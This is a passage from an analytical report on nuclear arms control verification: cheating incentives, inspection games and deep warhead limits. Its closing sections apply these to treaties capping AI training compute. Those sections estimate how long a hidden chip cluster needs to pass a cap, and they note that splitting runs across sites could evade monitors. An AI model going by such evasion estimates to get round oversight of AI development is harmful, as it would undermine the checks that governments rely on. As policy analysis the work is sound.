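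A small arsenal also raises a legal and moral problem. A few weapons pose the greatest threat when aimed at cities, but deliberately attacking civilians is unlawful. Payne adds that an enemy might not believe such a threat from a democracy. Erästö accepts the legal point but notes that advocates of small forces often propose other targets, such as power supplies, transport and military industry.

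Payne argues that leaders don't all behave alike, and lists times when they took great risks against a nuclear power. Mao shelled an island held by America's ally Taiwan in 1958, Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. These cases are evidence against the claim that deterrence will always work, but they are weaker evidence for large arsenals. The United States had an enormous numerical advantage in nuclear weapons in 1958 and 1962, and that didn't stop Mao or Khrushchev.

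### Missile defences and better weapons

Missiles that survive a first strike deter only if their warheads can reach their targets. If a defence can reliably stop 50 warheads, a country that wants 10 to arrive needs 60 to survive. If each attacking warhead has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, the defence raises the lowest safe limit from 20 to 120 without cheating, and from 44 to about 150 if the other side can hide 50 missiles.

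Erästö describes a similar Russian fear, that the United States could destroy most Russian missiles with accurate conventional weapons and shoot down the rest after launch. The threat is remote while Russia has thousands of warheads, but deep cuts would make it more concrete. Negotiators had already recognized this problem in 1972, when the SALT agreements severely limited missile defences. According to Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, the purpose was to stop an aggressor from believing it could attack by surprise and then block the retaliation.

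There is some evidence about where the danger begins. *Smaller and Safer*, a 2010 article in *Foreign Affairs*, reports simulations in which the United States and Russia each had 1,000 warheads on no more than 500 launchers. Neither side's security suffered, even with fairly extensive missile defences. This is compatible with George Lewis's estimate that defences become a problem below about 500 weapons. But the simulations measured retaliation against cities, so someone who shares Payne's view of what deters would not find them conclusive.

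Multiple warheads can also undo the protection shown in the table above. Suppose the limit of 200 applies to missiles, each missile carries three warheads, and each warhead has a kill probability of 0.2. The attacker's legal force includes 600 of the roughly 620 warheads it needs to leave the defender with 100 missiles. It has to hide only about seven missiles, compared with 420 when each carried one warhead.

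On the other hand, the victim's missiles carry three warheads each too, which makes each survivor more useful as well as making each missile a more attractive target. If the victim needs 100 surviving warheads instead of 100 surviving missiles, 34 missiles are enough, and the cheat must hide about 330. Russian planners seem to reason similarly. Erästö explains that they expect some of their silo-based missiles to escape an attack, and want those to carry many warheads and decoys to get through American defences.

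Better tracking is a more serious threat than extra missiles because it can defeat concealment. In the earlier example, an attacker that could find 20% of 200 mobile missiles left at least 160. If satellites and other sensors let it find 60%, it could destroy all but 80 with its legal force alone. A government worried about its mobile missiles should probably spend more effort watching its rival's sensors than searching for a few dozen hidden launchers. Erästö thinks that precision weapons and cyberattacks have made a disarming strike more feasible, but that attackers still can't be sure of success.

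### Other nuclear powers and allies

The calculations so far involve only two countries. Reppy and Kelleher put most of the smaller nuclear arsenals at 100 to 300 weapons in 2017. These forces are minor beside thousands of American and Russian warheads, but under a limit of 200 they would be as large as the American and Russian forces. If two countries with 200 missiles each attacked a third with 200, and each missile had an even chance of destroying its target, the third would have 50 left. The second attacker contributes as much as 200 hidden missiles would, without breaking the limit. A survivable force helps here too, since 128 missiles would be left if the kill probability were 0.2.

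A low limit is also harder to negotiate because it involves more parties. Reppy and Kelleher expect that reducing the United States and Russia to 500 weapons each may require the other nuclear states to join the talks. They also suspect that countries without nuclear weapons may be more tempted to acquire them when the gap to the largest arsenals is smaller.

Allies are another complication, mostly for the United States, which had promised nuclear protection to 30 countries by Reppy and Kelleher's count. An ally may want more reassurance than the United States needs for its own defence, because the ally has to believe that an American president would risk American cities to defend it. Payne fears that deep cuts would lead some allies to build their own arsenals.

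Supporters of cuts doubt that a promise to defend an ally needs a large arsenal to be believable. Reppy and Kelleher think American troops stationed abroad do more to make it believable, since an attack on the ally would kill them and draw the United States in. A large arsenal could also make defending an ally less dangerous by destroying most of an enemy's weapons before they can do damage. In his 2011 book on deterrence at low numbers, summarized in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Deterrence During Disarmament* (2011), James Acton argues that this reduced danger doesn't make political leaders bolder, because they seem to regard any nuclear exchange as devastating.

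Allies' reactions could still make a small violation more serious than its military effect alone. If inspectors found 50 hidden missiles that posed no threat to American submarines, an anxious ally might conclude that the agreement had failed and start its own weapons programme.

### Is a numerical edge usable in a crisis?

Even if a state that cheats can't disarm its rival, it might bargain harder because it has more weapons. One of Payne's two pieces of evidence for this is a general statement that superior numbers appear to have been a key to success in past nuclear crises. Payne cites a reference for it but doesn't describe the crises or separate the effect of nuclear superiority from the effect of being stronger in other ways.

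The Cuban missile crisis offers more specific evidence, but Payne and Forsyth draw nearly opposite lessons from it. Payne reports an assessment that the Soviet Union's nuclear inferiority profoundly affected its behaviour, and adds that American naval and air superiority around Cuba probably mattered too. Forsyth argues that the crisis showed a small force could inhibit the use of a large one. He quotes Henry Kissinger's recollection that the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 truly strategic warheads against about 2,000 American ones, and could still have done horrendous damage with whatever survived.

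The two readings are about different decisions. The small Soviet force may have helped to deter an American first strike, while the American advantage in numbers may have helped persuade Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles. The Cuban crisis is therefore some evidence that an advantage has political value even when it doesn't permit a disarming strike. But the American advantage was about 30 to 1. A country that hides 50 missiles in addition to its legal 200 has an advantage of only 1.25 to 1 over a rival that has only the legal 200, and Payne's evidence doesn't show that a difference of that size changes anyone's behaviour.

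The Cuban case also tests the exchange formula. Under the formula, 2,000 shots at 65 targets would leave practically nothing, even if each shot had only a 20% chance of a kill, but Kissinger expected some Soviet weapons to get through. Part of the gap is that not all the American weapons were ready to fire at once, but the larger reason is probably that repeated shots don't help much against targets an attacker can't locate. If so, the formula exaggerates what a hidden arsenal can do against a force that is even partly concealed.

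A secret advantage also can't intimidate a rival that doesn't know about it, and revealing it would show everyone that the cheater had broken the agreement. Payne's evidence on superiority is about advantages that both sides could see. A secret advantage might still make the cheater's own leaders more reckless, or give them a head start in an open race. Both seem more plausible than quiet blackmail with 50 missiles.

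One of Payne's examples supports the case for small forces. A former Indian army chief said that Pakistan's nuclear weapons stopped India from retaliating after the Mumbai terrorist attacks of 2008. Pakistan had fewer than 300 warheads and much weaker conventional forces than India. Payne still argues that a minimum-deterrence force would be more vulnerable to cheating unless the parties had reserves or far more intrusive inspections. This is correct as a comparison between large and small forces of the same kind, but Payne doesn't estimate how much cheating it would take to threaten a small force.

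### How low is safe

In *Low Numbers*, Acton (2011) concludes that most of the problems people associate with low numbers don't really come from the size of the arsenal. Acton proposes 500 warheads each for the United States and Russia, and no more than about half that for each of the other nuclear states. The parties would verify the destruction of warheads, including those in storage, phase out missiles with several warheads, limit some accurate conventional weapons and make their production plants more transparent.

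Acton (2012), in *Bombs Away?*, stresses that governments will agree to deep cuts only if several demanding conditions hold. Most of these conditions remove something that would make a disarming strike easier or let a country rebuild quickly, so Acton's confidence in 500 depends on meeting them. He considers rearmament probably the hardest problem, since a country that falls behind in conventional forces may decide to rebuild its nuclear arsenal.

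Reppy and Kelleher start from the same figure of 500 deployed weapons each. They think that level would leave mutual assured destruction intact, meaning either side could still destroy the other after being attacked. Going much lower would require changes in doctrine, forces and political relations. They don't name a safe minimum, because they think stability depends less on a fixed balance than on whether institutions can adapt to shocks.

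Another way to estimate how many warheads a country needs is to start from the damage needed for deterrence. A country that must be able to destroy 10 to 20 separate targets might want 100 to 200 deployed warheads to allow for losses. Suppose an attack destroys half of them, a quarter of the rest fail, and defences stop half of those that work. About 19 warheads arrive if the country started with 100, and 37 if it started with 200. A ceiling of 500 for every established nuclear power would leave a comfortable margin on these assumptions, though not on Payne's.

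In 1969 and 1970, according to Time, the Nixon administration looked for the lowest arms ceiling at which nobody could conceal a strategically significant violation. Survivable forces lower that ceiling because a violation must be larger to be significant, which makes it harder to hide.

Governments are moving away from deep arms limits. New START has expired, and the Atlantic Council cites an American projection that China will have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

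### From a few weapons to none

The argument that a small hidden arsenal might not matter fails if the limit is zero. Suppose each side may keep 10 missiles on submarines that nobody can find. A cheat that hides another 10 has twice the legal number, but the victim can still retaliate with all of its missiles. If the limit is zero, 10 hidden bombs give the cheat a nuclear monopoly, so the victim cannot retaliate in kind.

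The cheat also needs much less equipment. It doesn't need accurate missiles to threaten a disarmed rival, because any means of delivering a bomb to a city will do. The missing warheads in Wiesner's estimate would therefore be a direct threat. Inspectors could miss 50 missiles under a limit of 232 without upsetting the balance, but at zero, missing even a few bombs would be dangerous.

The Berlin crisis of 1948 and 1949 gives some idea of what a nuclear monopoly can achieve. Payne cites research in Soviet records suggesting that American nuclear weapons were the main thing that kept Stalin from using force over Berlin. Acton uses the crisis as evidence that a small arsenal can deter. But the Soviet Union didn't test its first bomb until August 1949, after the blockade of Berlin had ended, so the case is better evidence about a few weapons against a rival that has none than about two small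 arsenals facing each other. Even the American monopoly didn't prevent the blockade.

A disarmed country could respond to a cheat by rebuilding its own arsenal. Reppy and Kelleher point out that knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons is widespread and that many states have the industry to do it. They cite Anne Harrington's argument that the mere possibility of Iran building a bomb deterred military intervention. The ability to rebuild could therefore replace some of the deterrence that surviving weapons used to provide. But rebuilding would take time, and the cheat could threaten to attack the weapons plants before they produced anything. Every country would also have a reason to keep its plants ready, which brings back Acton's worry about rearmament.

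Schelling's later position fits this distinction. His 1960 calculations favoured high limits, yet Reppy and Kelleher list him in 2009 among the opponents of zero who nevertheless thought New START's 1,550 warheads were more than necessary. Missile defences also have a different effect at zero. A system that can stop ten warheads threatens a country that relies on ten surviving warheads, but if nobody is supposed to have nuclear weapons, the same system protects against a cheat with ten.

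## How inspection and the temptation to cheat change as limits fall

A country that hides weapons has to keep all of them hidden. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each hidden missile, and finding one doesn't help them find the others. They then miss all of k missiles with probability 0.95^k, so their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.95^k

The chance of detection is 40% for 10 hidden missiles, 92% for 50 and nearly 100% for 400. Large violations are usually detected, but at low limits a cheat may need only a small one. If the victim needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target, a cheat must hide about 80 missiles to reduce the survivors below 100 at a limit of 250, but only about 15 at a limit of 210. The same inspectors would have a 98% chance of detecting the larger violation and a 54% chance of detecting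 the smaller one.

The fewer missiles a cheat has to hide, the better inspectors would have to be at finding each one to keep a 90% chance of finding at least one. They need a 0.6% chance of finding each missile if 400 are hidden, 4.5% if 50 are, 21% if 10 are, and 90% if only one is. In a working paper on deep nuclear cuts, Ifft expects further American and Russian reductions to require more innovative and intrusive techniques.

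The formula favors inspectors because it treats each missile as a separate risk. A cheat could put all 50 in one tunnel, leaving inspectors only one site to find, although a large tunnel also needs builders, guards and electricity. On the other hand, a low limit makes each hidden missile easier to recognize as illegal. A photograph of a missile on a truck proves a violation if the limit is zero, but under a limit of 5,000, inspectors have to work out whether the missile is one of the legal ones.

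Inspectors are also more likely to discover a violation the longer it lasts. If they have a 5% chance of finding each hidden missile in a given year, they are as likely to find at least one of 10 missiles hidden for five years as at least one of 50 hidden for one year. Small violations are therefore most dangerous when the cheater can use them quickly.

### When cheating pays

Let G be what a cheat gains if nobody finds out, L what it loses if it gets caught, and d the chance of getting caught. On average, cheating brings (1 − d)G − dL. This is positive when:

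d < G/(G + L)

Suppose a country loses 10 if it is caught cheating, measured in the same units as the gain. Under a shallow limit, it has to hide 50 missiles to get an advantage worth 2, while under a deep limit it gets an advantage worth 20 by hiding 10. Each of the middle rows below changes either the number of missiles hidden or the value of the advantage, but not both.

| Gain if undetected | Chance of getting caught | Cheating pays if that chance is below | Average result of cheating |
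|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 17% | −9.1 |
| 20 | 92% | 67% | −7.7 |
| 2 | 40% | 17% | −2.8 |
| 20 | 40% | 67% | +8.0 |

With these numbers, cheating is worthwhile only when the larger gain and the smaller risk are combined. The other parties would have to triple the penalty, to about 30, to deter the cheat in the last row without better inspection.

They may find that hard, because the penalty depends on what they can still do after they discover the violation. A country with thousands of missiles has time to respond to 50 hidden ones, but a country with 100 might have to rebuild its arsenal while the cheat is already ahead. If this halves the expected loss to 5, the cheat in the last row will accept up to an 80% chance of getting caught.

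A country may also cheat because it thinks its rival is cheating, even if neither side wants an advantage. Suppose a secret stock would save the country from a loss of 20 if the rival is cheating. In the third row, where cheating for advantage is not worthwhile, cheating becomes worthwhile once the country thinks there is about a 24% chance that its rival is doing the same.

The inequality also ignores timing, and an inspector who finds a weapon after its owner has used it is no help. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat cheating as a race between the secret programme and the people looking for it. In each period the programme has a chance s of succeeding, and the other side has a chance t of noticing it. B is the benefit the two sides together get from the agreement, and W is what success would be worth to the cheat compared with getting caught and punished. Leaving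 out the cost of the programme and any discount on future gains, their condition for deterring a cheat becomes:

t ≥ s(W − B)/((1 − s)B)

If a period is a month and the programme has a 1% chance of succeeding each month, a 4% monthly chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when success is worth five times the benefit of the agreement. When success is worth ten times the benefit, the chance of detection must be 9%. If the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding each month, these figures rise to 44% and 100%. At 100%, inspectors would have to catch every attempt in the month it was made.

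Coe and Vaynman conclude that a country skilled in nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of 100 weapons than under a total ban, because cheating on a ban would change the balance of power more. This conclusion fits the argument against deep limits.

### Inspectors and cheats who anticipate each other

The chance of getting caught, which this report has so far treated as fixed, depends on how often inspectors look and how much evidence they need before accusing anyone. Inspectors choose both, and a potential cheat takes those choices into account. Economists and political scientists study this with inspection games, in which each side chooses its best policy given what it expects the other to do.

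*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) finds that the better the verification technology, the less often inspectors will use it. The table shows why. At the shallow limit, a 17% chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating. Inspectors must look a third of the time if each inspection catches a violation half the time, but only a sixth of the time if it always catches one. At the deep limit, the threshold rises to 67%, so a technique that catches violations half the time can't deter cheating even if inspectors use it constantly.

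Looking harder has a cost too, because inspectors sometimes accuse an innocent country. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, points out that deterrence depends on accepting honest compliance as well as on catching violations. A country that expects to face accusations anyway has less reason to comply. Let f be the chance of a false accusation. If a false accusation does as much harm to the accused as a true one, Weissenberger's condition simplifies, and cheating pays when:

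d < (G + fL)/(G + L)

With a gain of 2 from cheating and a loss of 10 from being accused, a 25% rate of false accusations raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 17% to about 38%. Inspectors who accuse on very little evidence will catch more cheats but may deter less cheating.

Weissenberger also allows for uncertainty about the rival. It might be a country that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it, one that would always cheat, or one that would never cheat. If we leave out incorrigible cheats, inspection is worth having only when:

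chance that the rival needs deterring > f × (cost of a false accusation ÷ cost of a missed violation)

If f is 10% and a false accusation harms the inspecting government half as much as a missed violation does, that government should do without inspection when it thinks there is less than a 5% chance that its rival needs deterring. If a deeper limit makes a missed violation five times as harmful, the threshold drops to 1%. A government might therefore sensibly trust a friendly rival at a high limit but insist on inspecting the same rival at a low one.

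American officials in the 1980s wanted inspection systems that would leave little doubt about Soviet compliance. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) built a game in which a better system leaves the inspecting government less sure what to believe when the system raises an alarm.

| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the rival is cheating | 30% | 76% |
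| Chance of an alarm if it is complying | 20% | 10% |
| How often the rival cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it is cheating, given an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it is cheating, given no alarm | 50% | 3% |

The better system deters most cheating, so when it raises an alarm, the inspecting government has to weigh good evidence of a violation against good reason to think its rival wouldn't risk one. In this example the two balance exactly. The government is still much better off, because there is less cheating and a clean result is much stronger evidence of compliance.

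In another of O'Neill's examples, a better inspection system slightly increases cheating, from 12.5% to 14.3%. The new system is especially good at avoiding false alarms, so the inspecting government becomes more cautious about accusing, and the rival takes advantage. Both sides still prefer the new system. O'Neill chose the numbers in these examples to show what can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

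Governments can tolerate less uncertainty about cheating when limits are low. If each side has thousands of missiles, a government can spend a year investigating a report of cheating that is as likely to be true as false. But when limits are so low that the suspected violation might already allow a disarming strike, the government may have to decide quickly, and risk either ignoring a real threat or breaking a treaty that its rival has kept.

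### Access that gives away too much

Deep limits may need better inspection, but Coe and Vaynman argue that giving inspectors free access is usually what prevents an agreement. Inspectors who can establish that a base contains no forbidden weapons also learn what else it contains and how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep its word. If deterring cheating takes more access than is safe to give, no agreement is possible. A deeper limit that makes cheating more rewarding increases the access needed to deter it, but does not by itself increase the access that is safe.

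Giving inspectors too much access can easily do more harm than cheating would. In the earlier example of 200 missiles on trucks, extra attacking missiles hardly changed the number of survivors, but better tracking could cut it from 160 to 80. If inspections revealed enough to make that tracking possible, a government would be safer facing 50 hidden missiles than accepting the inspections that could find them.

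This worry has arisen in practice. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft could freely photograph each other's territory, and the Soviet Union refused. Krass (1985), in *The politics of verification*, describes the proposal as partly a sincere attempt to reduce fear of surprise attack. But the United States then had the weapons it needed to attack Soviet nuclear forces, and mainly lacked accurate information about where they were.

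In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman prove that, without an agreement, a country in their model keeps inspectors out even when everyone already knows it is arming, because letting them in would weaken it in a conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence of a secret programme.

Senior American officials mistook Iraq's obstruction of inspections for a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. That office had been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access. Saddam also had good reason to refuse, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. In captured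 recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

In 1960 Wiesner answered this kind of argument by saying that disarmed states have less to hide. Inspectors can't reveal much about a country's weapons when it has few left, so it should be able to tolerate closer inspection as the limit falls. This is plausible if both sides disarm together, since information about targets is worth less to a country that has few weapons to attack them. It also fits the Soviet attitude of the time. In 1961 the Soviet negotiator Valerian Zorin said that his government favoured strict control over disarmament but firmly opposed control over armaments. As Krass sums it up, the Soviet view was that inspection without disarmament amounts to espionage.

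But Iraq still had a great deal to hide after it had disarmed. Britain between the world wars is a more awkward case for Wiesner, because it wanted to hide its weakness. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had dwindled. Britain could accept such low stocks only as long as other countries didn't know about them. It had also promised to defend France, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw the forces meant to back it. A country with very few weapons may have fewer secrets, but the remaining ones can be more valuable.

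Wiesner's reply seems strongest at limits near zero, provided the parties also reduce their other forces and do not seek to overthrow each other's governments. It is weakest at limits of one or two hundred, where each side still depends on a small force whose location it has to keep secret.

The best evidence that careful inspection design can help is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and industrial methods. Negotiators later settled on much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the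 banned type without revealing technical details of the other missiles made there.

This was a limit of zero, and both sides agreed to it knowing that some violations could escape notice. They could accept that risk because each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden intermediate-range missiles would not have changed much. Under an agreement to reduce all nuclear weapons to a very low level, neither side would have such a large remaining arsenal. Coe and Vaynman's theory still allows for such an agreement. If inspectors could learn whether a country was complying and nothing else, some level of inspection would support an agreement however strong the temptation to cheat.

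### Any breach, or only a serious one

The amount of inspection needed also depends on what inspectors have to catch. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they would detect, in time to respond, any cheating that posed a significant military risk. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, argued that any cheating large enough to matter militarily would be detected, so a cheat could hide only violations too small to be useful.

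Krass notes that Brown's argument assumes high force levels on both sides. We can estimate where it stops working. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each hidden missile, they have at least a 90% chance of detecting a violation of 45 or more. If each side needs 100 surviving missiles and each missile fired has a 50% chance of a kill, 45 hidden missiles are enough to upset the balance at a limit of about 229. Below that limit, a cheater can hide enough missiles to upset the balance and have more than a 10% chance of escaping detection. If missiles are much harder to destroy, with a 20% chance of a kill, a cheater needs about 420 hidden missiles even at a limit of 200, and Brown's argument holds comfortably.

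Standards based on a share of the total have the same problem. Under one proposal in Krass, a ban on making nuclear explosives would have been acceptable if inspectors could detect secret production of more than 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. Krass estimated that the 1% a year that might escape them was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown thought a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. If both countries cut their stockpiles by 98%, the same standard would require inspectors to detect 20 weapons' worth a year.

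Others want inspectors to catch every breach, however small. They argue that minor violations reveal a country's intentions, and that a government which tolerates them will lose credibility when it objects to major ones. Krass objects that this standard requires much more sensitive monitoring and inevitably produces more false alarms. The disagreement matters less at very low limits, where a handful of hidden weapons could be decisive. Inspectors then have to look for small violations for military reasons, which produces the extra false alarms anyway.

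A third group in the American debate took no reassurance from the lack of evidence of cheating. One of its members liked to say that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. Krass dismisses this as a tautology. He adds that nobody can prove the complete absence of cheating, so a government that demands such proof has ruled out arms control. Melman had argued similarly in the 1958 study *Inspection for Disarmament* that flawless inspection is neither possible nor necessary.

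The sceptics have a stronger case as limits fall. Suppose a government starts with a 10% suspicion that its rival is cheating, and inspectors find nothing. The suspicion should drop to below 1% if the inspectors had a 92% chance of detecting the violation, but only to about 6% if they had a 40% chance. A clean report is still some evidence of compliance, but not very strong evidence when the violation to worry about is small.

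People who start with different suspicions can also reasonably disagree about the same alarm. With O'Neill's better system, an alarm should raise a 1% suspicion of cheating to 7% and a 50% suspicion to 88%. O'Neill counted twelve Soviet violations or likely violations that the Reagan administration alleged in 1987. In six of them, the administration and the Arms Control Association, a group that supports arms control treaties, disagreed mainly about the facts.

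Krass prefers the military standard because it places fewer demands on a fragile system and focuses the debate on what nuclear weapons are for. People who think deterrence needs only a secure ability to retaliate can tolerate quite large violations, but people who think a numerical edge has political value can't, and better sensors won't settle that disagreement. A senator once asked Brown whether his wife would be happy to hear that he had been adequately faithful, and Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. Krass thinks the alternative to agreeing on a standard is no arms control.

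During the test-ban talks of 1963, seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts these talks and treats both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose there were 50 suspicious events a year and one of them was a test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Whether either number would deter cheating depends on G and L, which seismographs cannot measure. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

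Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has written a history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a test ban could point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so each side could choose the assumptions that suited it.

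### How these problems feed each other in AI

Daley expects the same difficulties to reinforce one another in any agreement to monitor AI training. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. They could also learn from this how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models.

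A government that fears this kind of espionage will restrict access. The restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand stronger proof. Providing that proof requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because the tools that can spot a forbidden run in a mass of data can also extract secrets from it, and a rival can store the data until it has better tools. Daley concludes that a monitor with better technology can make agreement harder to reach.

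Wiesner's reply is less helpful for AI training caps than it was for missiles. A country that agrees to a low cap on training keeps its chips unless the agreement also removes them. It can still use them for commercial services, intelligence and military planning, which it will want to keep private. A lower cap also means monitoring smaller clusters, which brings more legitimate businesses under inspection. But the cap might make one kind of secret less valuable, since companies limited to small training runs would be using fewer advanced methods that a monitor could steal.

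Daley argues from the history of arms control and does not measure how much monitors would learn. The sensor at the missile factory suggests that negotiators can sometimes break the cycle by checking the fact they need without revealing the secrets around it. Daley wants AI monitoring to work the same way, with the inspected country able to check what information monitors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secret information in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that the approach would work for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

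A lower cap also gives monitors less time to catch a secret run before it breaks the limit. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about three days to pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a month to pass one of 10^25. If monitors have a 5% chance each day of noticing the run, the chance that they notice it before it passes the cap is 14% in the first case and close to 80% in the second. Under a low cap, a run lasting only a few days may already be larger than anything honest developers can do, although lowering the cap doesn't make a run of any given size harder to detect. Daley points out that if monitors find the run after its owner has finished training and copied the model, the discovery provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

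## What a hidden training run gains under a compute or capability cap

A secret training run that goes undetected for a year can far exceed a low cap. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The table compares the compute from clusters of three sizes with the strictest and loosest ceilings in the treaty proposals, and with a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gave that figure for the largest known runs in late 2025. Developers usually keep the size of their runs secret, so the true record may be higher by now.

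| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Compared with a cap of 10^24 | Compared with a cap of 10^27 | Compared with 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 times | about 1/800 | about 1/400 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 126 times | about 1/8 | about 1/4 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1,260 times | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |

A cheat with 10,000 chips gains nothing under the loosest ceiling, but under the strictest it can do a training run 126 times the legal maximum. This looks like an extreme form of the argument against deep nuclear limits.

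These figures are rough. H100s work about twice as fast in lower-precision arithmetic, so a cheat that could train that way would do about twice as much computation in the same time. But it might have to hide the cluster by splitting it between buildings, and the chips would then exchange data more slowly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better techniques could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each jointly carry out a large run.

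### What 126 times the compute buys

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers call its average error the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that multiplying compute by k multiplied the loss by roughly k^(−0.05).

By this rule, a run 126 times the cap has about 21% less loss than the largest legal run, and a run 1.3 times the cap has about 1% less. Returns diminish quickly because each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 11% but takes ten times as many chips as the one before. A cheat with 1,000 chips would therefore get more than half the improvement it would get with 10,000.

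A 21% drop in loss can go with a large change in what a model can do. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that loss on OpenAI's private test fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 0.76 when the company's models began resolving open mathematical problems. That is a drop of 23%. The comparison is loose, because the two percentages come from different test texts and the later models also had much more training after pretraining. Still, the 0.05 power doesn't show that a 126-fold violation is harmless.

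### The rival may have a better old model

All of this assumes that the honest side's best model was trained under the cap, which is unlikely at the start of an agreement. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so a cheater would have to beat the best model the honest side trained before the cap.

A year of training on 10,000 chips provides only a quarter of the compute used in an old run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With the same methods, the secret model's loss would be about 7% higher than the old model's. The cheater would have used 126 times the compute the cap allows to train a model worse than the one its rival already uses legally. To match the old run within a year, the cheater would need about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

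The old models work a little like missiles on submarines, in that they make a small violation useless. If an agreement also withdrew them, the honest side would be left with models trained with 10^24 FLOP, and the 126-fold ratio would apply from the first day. People who worry about dangerous AI might want the old models withdrawn for other reasons, but that would make small hidden clusters more valuable.

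The protection also depends on which country cheats. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A Chinese cheater would first have to close that gap, while an American cheater would already be ahead.

### Why the comparison with old models is less reassuring than it looks

The amount of compute used in a training run is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model is. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, adds that some of these models advanced the frontier and some took considerably less compute. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^26 FLOP in about nine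 and a half months. A cheater that knew Anthropic's methods could therefore match most of the company's 2026 models with a cluster that seemed to be only a quarter of the size needed.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, from Anthropic's most capable line, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The hidden cluster would need about two years and five months for a run that size. But Nesov also guesses that newer methods have cut the requirement to about 10^26 FLOP, which would shorten the run to nine and a half months. Nesov is an outsider estimating from prices and published loss figures. If these estimates are even roughly right, a cheat most needs the latest methods, and a country whose own companies invented them already has them.

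The cheat can also start from an old model and train it further. A year on 100 hidden chips would provide 13 times the 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues allow for further training, and a year on 10,000 chips would provide 1,260 times that limit.

This further training can make a large difference. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss, about 0.279, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, which combines many tests into a single score. Most of the improvement must have come after pretraining.

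Anthropic has not published how much compute that took, so it is hard to know what 10,000 hidden chips could add to the best old model. But the cheat would only have to do more with that model than the honest side's 10^23 FLOP allows, without repeating the run that produced it. The 40,000-chip threshold therefore applies to a cheat that starts from nothing, and a country that has a leading model's weights could gain something with far fewer chips.

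### A cap on one run and a cap on all research

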